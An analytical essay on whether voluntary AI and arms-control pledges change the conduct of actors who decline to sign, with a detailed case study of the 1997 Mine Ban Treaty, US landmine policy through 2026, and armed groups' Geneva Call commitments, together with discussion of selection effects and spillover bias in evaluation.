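# Do voluntary AI pledges change the behavior of actors who decline to sign?

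## How a pledge could affect those who do not sign it

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce. Several concern artificial intelligence. In 2018, researchers and companies promised to take no part in lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In 2023, a group of governments endorsed a political declaration on military AI. In 2024, at a summit in Seoul, some frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability) made commitments about the safety of their models. Some of the most important governments and companies did not sign.

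Voluntary pledges are now common well beyond AI. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) argues that nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow treaties in US practice, and that many of the most consequential recent US agreements were wholly or largely nonbinding.

Raustiala (2005) points out in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* that the states least likely to join an agreement are those that would have to change the most. A country with a large weapons programme would give up much more by renouncing autonomous weapons than a country with no arms industry, but its restraint would also matter far more. The 1997 landmine ban fits this pattern. Bower (2011), in *Authority in the Breach?*, lists the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran among the states that declined it. A pledge that affects only its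 signatories may therefore mostly affect actors that had little to change. It would matter more if it also produced spillover, a change in a non-signatory's conduct that the pledge caused.

### Decliners and the uninvited

A non-signatory is any actor that has not signed, whatever the reason. A decliner is an actor that was invited or eligible to sign and did not. Rebel groups, for example, cannot join the landmine treaty, which is open only to states, so their absence from it is not evidence of what they think about mines. But Geneva Call offers armed groups a separate written commitment against mines, and Colombia's FARC guerrillas were decliners of that commitment. Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues report in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* that Geneva Call had tried without success since 2006 to get FARC to sign.

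Some non-signatories were offered the pledge and refused, often giving reasons, while others were never asked and may agree with all of it. Counting the two groups together makes non-signatories look more hostile to the pledge than they are, and good behaviour by those never asked can be mistaken for a sign that those who refused have changed their minds. A company founded a year after the signing belongs with those never asked until someone offers it the pledge.

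### What treaties have and promises lack

Much of the best evidence about outsiders comes from weapons treaties, because monitors have tracked the conduct of states outside them for years. Applying that evidence to pledges takes some care. Raustiala treats legal force as a yes-or-no property, separate from how much an agreement demands and how closely anyone checks, so a pledge can be strict and well monitored, and a treaty can be vague. The weapons treaties, however, come with detailed obligations and checks. Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, as published by the United Nations, the states it legally binds normally have ten years to clear contaminated land. They must report every year by 30 April, answer another party's request for clarification within 28 days, and back the ban with criminal penalties at home. Each party must also "make its best efforts to discourage States not party"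 from using the weapon, as the disarmament group Article 36 quotes the treaty.

A pledge need not contain any of this, and it is also easier to make. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that ratifying a treaty is usually harder for a government than announcing a policy, because the coalition behind the treaty must include people who want to bind the government as well as people who like the policy. Outsiders have less reason to believe that signatories will keep a promise that was easy to make.

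Treaty evidence is therefore better at showing that pledges would fail than that they would work. If a ban with deadlines, reports and a duty to lobby outsiders doesn't change what those outsiders do, a bare promise probably won't either, but a promise might fail even where a ban succeeds. Pledges do demand less, so they can attract actors that a treaty would scare off. They can also acquire legal weight over time. Raustiala notes that pledges often feed into customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them and believe that the law requires it.

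### How a norm spreads

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the best-known account of how norms spread between states, describes three stages. During emergence, committed campaigners try to persuade governments one at a time, and little happens in a country without a domestic movement. In the cascade, adoption speeds up because other governments have already adopted the norm. Governments now join without pressure at home, because they respond to praise, censure and sometimes sanctions from abroad, and want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. With internalisation, the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone debates it, as with women's right to vote.

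Finnemore and Sikkink say norms rarely reach the tipping point between emergence and cascade before about a third of all states have adopted them. Their main example is women's suffrage. By 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, twenty states had adopted it, roughly a third of those that existed then. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years.

The one-third figure is a rule of thumb from a few cases. Finnemore and Sikkink call it tentative and acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will. Many norms never tip. It also matters which states adopt the norm. A "critical state" is one whose absence would compromise the norm's practical goal, so a country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. Not every critical state has to join, however. The landmine norm cascaded after the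 United States had refused the treaty. The political scientist Petrova argues that norms can spread partly because great powers oppose them, provided that campaigners and leading states push hard.

The theory fits AI pledges only loosely. Its threshold of a third of the world's states has no obvious counterpart in an industry where a handful of companies train the strongest models. A bigger problem is that the theory explains why outsiders join, and it explains less about actors that never do. If those actors change their conduct, the cause must be something other than joining.

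A pledge could affect outsiders, the actors that do not sign it, in several ways. Stigma, the damage to reputation from doing what a norm condemns, can harm an outsider that never accepted the norm. Suppliers, banks and investors may stop doing business with an outsider because they have signed the pledge themselves or do not want to be associated with an actor that has not. Allies that have signed may refuse to join operations in which the outsider does what the pledge prohibits. The pledge's terms may become legally binding on outsiders through customary law or a statute that copies them. An outsider may imitate the signatories because their practice looks useful or has become the professional standard. A pledge could also have the opposite effect if an outsider exploits the signatories' restraint. In Gleditsch and colleagues' model of civil war, each side's renunciation of mines counts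 as a military gain for its enemy.

### Why outsiders make a poor control group

One problem with testing a pledge by comparing signatories with non-signatories is the selection effect. Signatories may behave well because those who already behaved that way are the ones who sign. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) compares this to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy decline, researchers cannot separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the disease.

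Von Stein studied Article VIII, an International Monetary Fund rule under which states promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, and concluded that the commitment had little constraining power of its own. In data for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories imposed restrictions in about 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76%. But among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed. The Fund encouraged countries to lift their restrictions first and sign afterwards.

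Simmons and Hopkins dispute this, and their objection applies to pledges too. A commitment can screen out the unwilling and also keep the willing from breaking it when they are later tempted. Governments that change their policies before signing may do so because they plan to sign, in which case the early improvement is part of the effect. Simmons and Hopkins also question von Stein's statistics. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to Simmons's earlier estimate of a reduction of up to 27 percentage points in the chance of restrictions. The size of the effect remains unsettled, but the exchange shows that a raw gap between signatories and outsiders is very weak evidence of a commitment's effect.

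Following both groups over time seems to help, since it allows for their different starting points. It brings in a problem of its own. A control group has to be one that the treatment does not reach, and if a pledge has any spillover, it reaches the outsiders. Take an invented weapon and an invented pledge against it, and count the percentage of years in which states use the weapon:

| Group | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
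|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| Outsiders | 40% | 20% | −20 points |

The standard before-and-after comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts the outsiders' change from the signatories' change:

(5 − 10) − (20 − 40) = +15 percentage points

Use of the weapon halved among both the states that signed and those that did not, and the pledge may have caused both declines. Someone who took the comparison between the two groups at face value would conclude that signing made states use the weapon more.

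If the pledge changes signatories' behavior by *s* and outsiders' by *n*, and neither group would have changed without it, the comparison yields *s* − *n*. Here that is −5 − (−20), or +15. An evaluator wants *s*, which the comparison gives only when there is no spillover (*n* is zero). The more a pledge restrains outsiders, the worse it looks. The selection effect adds to the distortion, because signatories that started at 10% could not have fallen by 20 points. Comparing proportional changes instead gives an apparent effect of zero, since both groups fell by half, and that may be just as wrong.

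The same four numbers could also occur if the pledge had no effect. A regional war ended, and most of the states fighting in it may simply have been ones that had not signed the pledge. The table is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Voluntary environmental programmes, in which a government offers companies publicity or technical help in return for meeting environmental goals, may influence companies that never join. Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, argue that useful information about cutting pollution is likely to spread to these companies, so after the early phases of even a successful programme, it may be impossible to detect any difference between them and participants. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, tested the idea on 33/50, a US Environmental Protection Agency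 programme, and found that ignoring this spillover can lead evaluators to underestimate a programme's impact significantly.

Spillover should not be used to explain every disappointing result, though. A trade-press report, EPOnline's *Study* (2008), describes a review by Darnall and Sides, who pooled nine earlier studies and found that non-participants outperformed companies in self-monitored programmes by 24%. The spread of information might help outsiders match participants, but it does not so easily explain why outsiders would do better. Darnall's explanation was that some participants took credit for joining without doing the work, and that some outsiders had set themselves harder goals. Both are quite possible with AI pledges that nobody checks.

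### A test for each case

A single comparison cannot isolate a pledge's effect on those who do not sign it, so every case, from landmines to AI safety, needs the same four checks: what the non-signers did, when they did it, what reasons they gave, and what else could explain it.

Evidence on timing should establish whether the outsider changed course after the pledge or had begun to do so earlier. The IMF figures show why this evidence has to cover several years before signature. Simmons and Hopkins argue that actors may also change their behavior in anticipation, so the date that matters is sometimes the start of the campaign for a pledge.

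Conduct means actions that an observer could count, such as weapons used, made or exported, or safety tests run and published. The list of non-signers has to stay fixed from the start. Otherwise, when a state reforms and then signs, its improvement counts toward the signers, and the remaining non-signers look worse as a group although none of them has changed.

Stated reasons are weaker evidence than conduct, but they can link a change in conduct to its cause. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the United States would not have needed to explain why it kept landmines in Korea if there were no norm against them. Bower studies what governments outside the landmine treaty say as well as what they do. Such statements show that a government knows about the norm and expects criticism for breaking it, but not that it would have acted differently without the norm, since officials have an incentive to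 present even a budget cut as a matter of principle. Silence is also hard to interpret, because governments rarely justify following a norm that everyone takes for granted.

Rival explanations include the end of a war, a cheaper or better weapon, a new law and pressure from customers who have never heard of the pledge. Often the best way to choose between them is to compare outsiders that were more and less exposed to the pledge. If a pledge works through suppliers, outsiders that depend on signatory suppliers should change more than those that do not. In the invented example, suppose that nearly all of the fall from 40% to 20% came from states whose main supplier had signed and then stopped deliveries, citing the pledge. It would then be reasonable to attribute most of the fall to the pledge. If the fall came instead from states whose wars had just ended, the pledge would explain little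 or none of it.

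## Landmines: states outside the 1997 treaty

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. The treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. States that join promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer these mines (quoted in Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and they cannot attach reservations to exempt, for example, a dangerous border. The ban excludes anti-vehicle mines but includes antipersonnel mines that destroy themselves after a set time, which American officials have long defended as the responsible kind.

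The ban's supporters deliberately bypassed the usual UN forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so the states that used mines most could block strong limits, and its talks had produced only modest ones. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban. The negotiators knew that some important states would stay out, but according to Bower, they calculated that an absolute ban would do more good than a weaker one with wider support. The United States took part in the negotiations but refused to sign because the treaty would have prohibited mines in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. China, Russia, India and several other military powers also declined to join, although the treaty is open to all states.

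Most of what is known about the conduct of outsiders comes from *Landmine Monitor*, the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The campaign shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in bringing about the treaty, so it is not a neutral observer, but no other body has followed the subject as closely for as long. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 states parties, meaning states legally bound by the treaty, and 31 states outside it. The 2026 edition has 162 parties, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by a mine-clearance charity. Five European states left between December 2025 and February 2026, and Lebanon joined in May:

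166 − 5 + 1 = 162

The 2026 summary also mentions the Marshall Islands and Tonga as recent members, but both joined in 2025 and were already among the 166. The number of states outside the treaty has risen from 31 to 35.

### Restraint outside the treaty

Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers*, an article he later developed into a book of the same name, makes the main scholarly case that the treaty changed outsiders' conduct. He argues that the treaty created a new social standard, which changed the behavior of members and also of non-members, "including major military powers like the United States". He regards landmines as a hard case for his theory, since most theories predict that governments will resist outside rules on national security.

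The United States, China and Russia never joined the treaty, but Global Rift notes that for years the most important holdouts mostly did without antipersonnel mines. This seems consistent with the treaty having influenced states outside it.

This restraint is weaker evidence of spillover than it looks, however, because a government at peace has little reason to lay new minefields. A better test would be whether states that used mines in the 1990s and never joined the treaty held back in wars after 2000 in which they would once have laid them. If they did, that would be good evidence for Bower.

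The treaty also prohibits activities other than use, including stockpiling. Bower criticizes studies of treaties for concentrating on ratification and full compliance, and so missing partial adaptation, in which an outsider follows some of the rules. Outsiders have adapted much less on stocks, and a state that stops using mines but keeps them in storage can start again within days. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, Global Rift reports from the 2026 *Landmine Monitor*, but a June 2026 report by the UN human rights office estimated that states still hold millions, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*.

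### What outsiders say about the ban

Bower also counts what outside governments say as evidence. They generally endorse the treaty's aim of eventually eliminating antipersonnel mines, even while explaining why they cannot give them up yet. In December 1999, only Lebanon, then outside the treaty, voted against a UN General Assembly resolution supporting it.

Bower thinks the treaty has some authority even over governments that deny it has any, because the ban builds on older rules about protecting civilians. China, Russia and the United States all say they accept those rules. In his account, they can reject the treaty's particular obligations but find it awkward to reject its purpose, so they end up arguing about exceptions and timing.

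This is a plausible account of diplomacy, but such statements have been a poor guide to conduct in war, because a government can endorse an aim without giving anything up. Russia, like other powers, claimed to support the wider norms behind the ban, but its forces have since laid antipersonnel mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

American statements are more informative because they are longer and give reasons. In January 2020 the Pentagon announced that its forces could again plan to use antipersonnel mines anywhere in the world. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy*, the official announcement, calls mines a vital tool and then spends much of its length on safety. It says the mines would destroy themselves or, failing that, deactivate, and that the chance of one remaining active after its set period was 6 in a million. Officials evidently felt they had to answer the charge that mines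 kill civilians long after a war.

But that charge is older than the treaty, and the announcement responds to it using the standards of a different agreement, the mine rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Nothing in it suggests embarrassment about departing from the Ottawa ban. It describes giving up mines as irresponsible because doing so would put American troops at risk. The statement is therefore good evidence of a norm against leaving live mines behind, but it does little to show that the United States felt bound by the norm against having them.

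### Whether custom could bind non-parties

The ban could become legally binding on states that never accepted the treaty only through customary law. For a customary rule to form, states must follow the practice and believe that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. A government that keeps its mines in storage because it is at peace may meet the first requirement, but its restraint is not evidence of the second.

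In the *Lotus* case of 1927, which Bower quotes, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the rules binding states come from their own free will, as expressed in treaties or in "usages generally accepted as expressing principles of law". Even this classic statement of the view that states must consent to their obligations therefore allows obligations to arise outside treaties.

Some argue that the ban has become customary international law, because the treaty binds 162 of 197 states and the major powers outside it largely refrained from using mines for years. But the treaty already obliges its parties to avoid mines, so their restraint is weak evidence of a separate rule that binds everyone. The practice of states outside the treaty matters more. The International Court of Justice has also held that the practice behind a customary rule should include that of the states whose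 interests the rule specially affects. For landmines, these are presumably the large military powers and the states with hostile neighbours, many of which did not join. A state can also escape a customary rule if it objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming. The United States could try this argument, but its promises in 2014 and 2022 to follow much of the treaty would make its objection look less consistent.

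The European withdrawals are further evidence against a customary ban. If customary law already prohibited antipersonnel mines for every state, leaving the treaty would not have made it lawful for Finland or Poland to use them. These governments withdrew because they believed it would change what they were allowed to do.

Bower uses the two requirements to measure influence, without adopting the whole legal doctrine. They are helpful for this, but on present evidence the ban is probably legally binding only on the treaty's members. A voluntary pledge would be further from legally binding non-signatories, since even its signatories do not think the law obliges them to keep it.

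### The United States, 1992–2026

The United States is the best test of the treaty's effect on a state that declined to join, because it publishes its landmine policy and has fought several wars since 1997 in which it could have used mines.

U.S. forces used about 118,000 landmines in the 1991 Gulf War, mostly anti-tank mines but also some antipersonnel ones, according to a 2002 report by Congress's audit office. The only known use since then was in 2002, when, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Special Operations troops in Afghanistan used antipersonnel mines while waiting for a helicopter to pick them up. Amnesty International USA says the United States last exported the mines in 1992 and last produced them in 1997.

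Policy changed far more often than conduct:

| Period | What US policy allowed | Known US use of antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2014 | Self-destructing mines anywhere; long-lasting mines only in Korea, and only until 2010 | None |
| 2014–2020 | No antipersonnel mines outside Korea | None |
| 2020–2022 | Self-destructing mines anywhere | None |
| 2022–2025 | No antipersonnel mines outside Korea | None, but two transfers to Ukraine |
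| Since December 2025 | Self-destructing mines anywhere | None confirmed |

Bill Clinton's administration set a goal of joining the treaty by 2006, but George W. Bush's administration dropped that goal in 2004, according to Just Security. Barack Obama's administration then moved back towards the treaty. In June 2014, at a conference of the treaty's members in Mozambique, the American delegation announced that the United States would no longer produce or acquire antipersonnel mines, and that it was working on solutions that would "ultimately" let it join. In September the administration gave up using the mines outside Korea, began planning to destroy stocks not needed to defend South Korea, and promised not to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone outside Korea to do what the treaty prohibits.

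This is the clearest evidence of the treaty's influence on American policy. The government announced a change at the members' conference and took the wording of a later promise directly from the treaty. Low military need might explain why a country stops laying mines, but not why its officials describe their policy in the language of an agreement they have refused to sign.

Donald Trump's first administration cancelled the policy in January 2020. The Department of Defense said that the strategic environment had changed since 2016 and that the earlier restrictions had left the military with a "critical capability gap". The European Union condemned the decision and called any use of mines completely unacceptable. The United States kept the new policy until June 2022, when Joe Biden's administration aligned American policy on use outside Korea with the treaty's main provisions, according to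 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024).

Biden's policy also ruled out transfers except for purposes such as mine clearance, but his administration broke this rule in November 2024 by agreeing to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. It approved a second delivery twelve days later despite widespread criticism (Stimson Center). Ukraine is a party to the treaty, which prohibits it from acquiring mines, so the United States was helping a member break the treaty after promising not to help others do so. Mine survivors protested against the decision that month at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

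The second Trump administration cancelled Biden's policy as well. In a memorandum of 2 December 2025, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2025), ordered a review and issued an interim policy, effective immediately, that set no geographic limits on the use of mines. The commanders who run American operations in each region of the world may now authorise mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. The military may again develop and produce mines, and it will destroy only stockpiled mines that no longer work or are unsafe.

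The department kept one restriction, a ban on using "persistent" mines, which lack mechanisms to destroy and deactivate themselves. Every mine it lays must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days, with a backup that deactivates the mine if this fails.

The review was supposed to recommend a new policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. No new policy appears to have been published. In April, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon what its current policy was. The interim policy is written to apply until the secretary signs another, so it is presumably still in force.

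The letter was a response to evidence that American aircraft had scattered anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. The aircraft seem to have used the Gator system, which can carry both anti-vehicle and antipersonnel mines, but The Philadelphia Inquirer found no sign of antipersonnel mines in the images from Iran. If there were none, the United States used only anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits, and not the antipersonnel mines it bans. Respect for the norm could explain this, but an air force trying to stop vehicles might have made the same choice for purely military reasons.

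### Why American forces stopped using mines

The presidential restrictions cannot fully explain American restraint, because it continued without them. From 2004 to 2014 the United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan under a policy that allowed self-destructing antipersonnel mines, and it is not known to have used any. Either something else made commanders reluctant to use them or they did not need them.

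There is a good case that American forces did not need mines. FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobby group, quotes General Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, as saying in 1995 that American mines killed more Americans than enemies, and that he knew of no recent war in which they had really channelled an opposing force. It also cites the audit office's 2002 report on the Gulf War, which found that the Pentagon had supplied no data showing that its mines had any effect there. FCNL campaigns against mines and chose sources that support its position, but a Marine commandant and government auditors had no obvious reason to play down a useful weapon.

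The Pentagon's 2020 announcement and 2025 memorandum both call mines a force multiplier, but they mainly address wars in which American troops have to hold ground against a numerically superior enemy. The United States has not fought such a war since the treaty. The two documents are therefore weak evidence that stigma helps explain why commanders went two decades without laying mines, and American restraint in Iraq and Afghanistan is weak evidence of what the United States would do in such a war.

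The invasions of Iraqi-held territory in 1991 and 2003 make a more useful comparison. American forces attacked the same army with tanks and aircraft both times, but they used antipersonnel mines in 1991 and, as far as anyone knows, none in 2003. Since the general type of war was the same, it does not explain the difference. The treaty might explain it, partly because Britain, the main American ally in 2003, had joined and could not assist with mine-laying. The lessons of 1991 might explain it equally well, since auditors had questioned the value of the mines only months before the 2003 invasion.

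Domestic pressure began too early to be an effect of the treaty. Congress imposed the export moratorium in 1992, at the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy, five years before the signing in Ottawa. The international campaign was just forming that year. Exports are the clearest case of lasting American restraint, and the treaty can at most have helped keep an existing rule in place. The campaign and the domestic pressure overlapped, though, because American veterans' and humanitarian groups took part in both. The end of production in 1997 fits the treaty's timetable better.

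Existing treaty rules explain much of what has survived in American landmine policy. The United States is bound by the Amended Mines Protocol of 1996, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires antipersonnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy and deactivate themselves. American policy extends this requirement to every mine, including those that soldiers place by hand. Both Trump administrations kept this stricter rule but cancelled the commitments modelled on the Ottawa ban, which the United States had refused to join. Those commitments had lasted about five years the first time and three and a half the second.

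The treaty's effect on the United States was probably real but narrow. It gave sympathetic administrations a standard they could adopt piece by piece and a conference at which to announce it. It did not stop the next administration from dropping that standard, or the Biden administration from sending mines to Ukraine once the war there made them seem useful. The treaty may also have contributed to two decades in which the United States used almost no mines, but the country's low need for them explains that about as well.

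### New use and withdrawals since 2022

Several other states outside the treaty have used mines openly or on a large scale. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively since 2014 and on a mass scale since 2022. Global Rift reports that the 2026 *Landmine Monitor* lists Russia as a recent user and an apparent producer. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) describes widespread mine use by both Myanmar's army and the militias fighting it. Myanmar recorded 1,891 casualties in 2025, the most in the world for the third year running. Human Rights Watch reports new mine use by Iran and North Korea between 2024 and mid-2025, which Common Dreams (2025) says was along their borders.

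That makes four reported users among the 31 states outside the treaty in 2025. The treaty was also in force during the earlier years of lower mine use, so it cannot explain the increase. A large war in Europe and tense borders elsewhere are much better explanations, and they suggest that use was lower before partly because there were fewer wars in which states outside the treaty wanted mines. The other 27 states are not among the reported users, and they include China, India, Israel and Pakistan, four of the most heavily armed states outside the treaty. Most of the 27 were not fighting a major ground war, so the list of users alone cannot show whether the norm restrains them.

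Casualty figures are poor evidence of mine use. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, but many of these weapons were old. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half to 1,602, mainly because civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government and walked into contaminated areas.

The treaty has also lost five members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five cited Russia as their reason. By October 2026 Finland was seeking a million landmines, according to a headline carried in Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria*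 (2026).

In this case an outsider, Russia, influenced the members. Ukraine's foreign ministry complains that Russian mine-laying gives "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", which is the danger that an outsider will exploit members' restraint. Russia's mines were only part of the reason for the withdrawals, since its neighbours fear an invasion whatever weapons it might involve. But the treaty offered them nothing in return for giving up a means of defence, and it could not make Russia do the same. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed remote. Their record looks rather like von Stein's account of the IMF rule, in which states make commitments when they are easy to keep.

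Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war at that point stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. The other parties have since reaffirmed that Ukraine remains a member. In a statement to a meeting of the parties, Human Rights Watch cited several indications that Ukrainian forces have used antipersonnel mines since 2024 and that people in Ukraine are making them, although the scale is unclear. Ukraine promised in 2023 to look into earlier allegations but has not reported any findings.

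If Ukraine, a treaty member, has used mines, then members and outsiders differ less than their records before 2022 suggest. Membership does seem to have affected Ukraine's position, since other governments can demand an investigation and its use of mines, if confirmed, would be illegal as well as open to criticism. Russia, as a non-member, faces only criticism. Still, in a long ground war between the two, the treaty's legal force may not have been enough to keep Ukraine from using mines, and Russia had even less to restrain it.

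Lebanon joined the treaty on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, and the treaty took effect there on 1 November. Human Rights Watch urged other governments, especially in the Middle East and North Africa, to follow (*Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Lebanon's decision counts against the idea that states accept the ban only when they feel safe. But mines are mainly a clearance problem for Lebanon, and it stands to gain help for survivors and contaminated communities. Israel, Iran and Egypt, which remain outside the treaty, would have to give up more, and Lebanon's accession has not yet led any of them to join.

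## Armed groups' landmine pledges and the governments they fight

Rebel groups lay many of the world's new mines, and since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has offered them an alternative to the mine ban treaty, called the Deed of Commitment. Some groups signed it when the government they were fighting had not yet joined the treaty, and researchers have checked whether that government then joined. These cases are the closest measured parallel to the question of whether one actor's voluntary pledge changes the behavior of a rival that has declined to make one. The parallel is imperfect because the two sides are at war and the government responds by joining a binding treaty, not by making a pledge.

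### What the groups promise

A group that signs the Deed accepts much the same ban as the treaty's members. The ban covers home-made devices set off by a victim, but not bombs that a fighter sets off by remote control. The group must also help clear mines, discipline fighters who break the ban, and let Geneva Call inspect the areas the group controls. According to Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?*, the Deed is legally a unilateral declaration and gives the group no new status. It is therefore a voluntary pledge, but with unusually strong inspection.

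Geneva Call (2007) reported that 34 groups had signed by October 2007, and that 16 of them had used mines or faced allegations of using them. It judged that signatories had largely kept the ban. Geneva Call was assessing its own programme, but its investigators did find violations. After the Philippine army blamed the Moro Islamic Liberation Front for a series of explosions, they established that the group had put string-pulled devices around its camps, believing the Deed allowed them. The group agreed to stop.

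According to the same report, nine groups that had not signed banned or limited their use of mines after contact with Geneva Call and its partners. Colombia's ELN guerrillas said in 2003 that they would not sign. In 2005 they announced that they had cleared a 15-kilometre stretch of road. Later that year they said they would map their mines, warn nearby communities and remove mines with no military purpose. This looks like the partial adaptation that Bower describes among states, but it is hard to confirm because the Colombian government did not let international specialists check the cleared road. Geneva Call's direct persuasion may also have mattered more than the example of the groups that had signed.

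Some groups supported the ban but declined to sign because they feared that independent monitors would be unable to reach their territory and clear them if they were falsely accused of laying mines. Others said they needed mines against a better-armed enemy, or would give them up only if the government did the same. Gleditsch and colleagues note that FARC, which never signed, began removing mines in 2015 as part of Colombia's peace process. Armed groups in Colombia have continued to use mines since then, according to Landmine Monitor (2025).

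### Sudan, 1996–2003

Sudan best fits the idea that an armed group's pledge can influence the government it is fighting. The government fought the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), a southern rebel movement, from 1983 to 2005. It signed the mine treaty on 4 December 1997 but would not be legally bound until it ratified. The SPLM/A signed the Deed in October 2001 and used the occasion to ask for international pressure on the government to ratify the treaty, according to documents collected in Sanjay and Cockerill's *Commitment of Non-State Armed Groups*. In September 2002 the two sides and the United Nations agreed to cooperate on mine clearance. The cabinet unanimously endorsed the treaty in May 2003, according to Landmine Monitor (2003), and Sudan ratified it on 13 October, according to the treaty's official page on the country (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Sudan*).

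The SPLM/A's pledge plausibly influenced the Sudanese government's decision to ratify the treaty. Swissinfo's *Sudanese rebels sign up to landmine ban* explained at the time that some governments that had signed the treaty but not ratified it were still using mines, and justified this by pointing to rebels who did the same. A rebel pledge weakens that excuse. Martin Barber, then head of the UN Mine Action Service, concluded from conversations with senior Sudanese officials that the government would not have felt able to ratify without the SPLM/A's commitment. Geneva Call says its own interviews with both sides confirmed this. Barber's account is second-hand but much more specific than most evidence on why a government joined a treaty.

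Other factors also favored ratification. The two sides reached ceasefire agreements in 2002 and were negotiating peace, which made mines less useful to both. Many donors would pay for mine clearance only where the recipient had renounced mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross thanked a domestic group, the Sudan Campaign to Ban Landmines, for its part in the ratification (Sudan Tribune, *Sudan ratifies anti-mine convention*, 2003). Sudan was also an easier case than a government that had rejected the treaty, because it had accepted the ban in principle nearly four years before the rebels signed anything. Their pledge can therefore at most have hastened ratification.

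It is less clear that anyone's conduct changed. The SPLM/A said it had stopped using mines in 1996, and a Geneva Call officer told Gleditsch and colleagues that it had stopped before it signed, which would make its later restraint a selection effect. But in March 2003 a senior SPLM/A official conceded that there "may have been limited mine use" by its fighters, and that October both sides were still accusing each other of using mines, according to Sudan Tribune's *Gov’t ratifies mine ban treaty* (2003). Ten years later, monitors reported mine use by government forces in Sudan and in newly independent South Sudan, which the former rebels now ruled. UNA-UK's *A mine-free world* points out that both countries were by then bound by the treaty.

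### Why a government might follow its enemy

Gleditsch and colleagues model a game between a government and an armed group. The government first decides whether to join the treaty, and the group then decides whether to sign the Deed. If the group signs and the government has not joined, the government gets a second chance to join. Finally, each side that has signed decides whether to keep its promise, without knowing what the other will do.

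In the model, the government gains reputation, *r*, if it joins first, gains nothing if it joins after the rebels, and loses 2*r* if they sign and it still refuses. Keeping the promise means giving up a useful weapon, a military loss of *w*. A "nice" government expects to lose 2*w* if it is caught with mines, which is more than the mines are worth, so it complies. A "mean" one expects to lose only *w*/2, so it signs and cheats. Armed groups also come in both types, and neither side knows which type it faces.

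Suppose that *r* is 3 and *w* is 5. These are the payoffs for a "nice" government, leaving out anything that does not depend on its choice:

| | Joins the treaty | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| The rebels have not signed and are not expected to | 3 − 5 = −2 | 0 |
| The rebels have signed | 0 − 5 = −5 | −6 |

This government stays out if the rebels haven't signed, but joins once they do. In general, a "nice" government joins on its own only if the military cost, *w*, is less than *r*, but follows the rebels if *w* is less than 2*r*. The rebels' pledge therefore changes its decision only when *w* is between *r* and 2*r*. A "mean" government follows even when *w* is almost 4*r*, because it does not intend to give up its mines, so the governments easiest to shame into joining are also the least likely to comply.

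This result depends heavily on the penalty of 2*r*. Gleditsch and colleagues acknowledge that if the penalty for refusing after the rebels sign were only as large as the benefit of joining first, any government willing to follow would have joined at the start, and the rebels' pledge would make no difference. They assume the penalty is twice that benefit and do not measure it.

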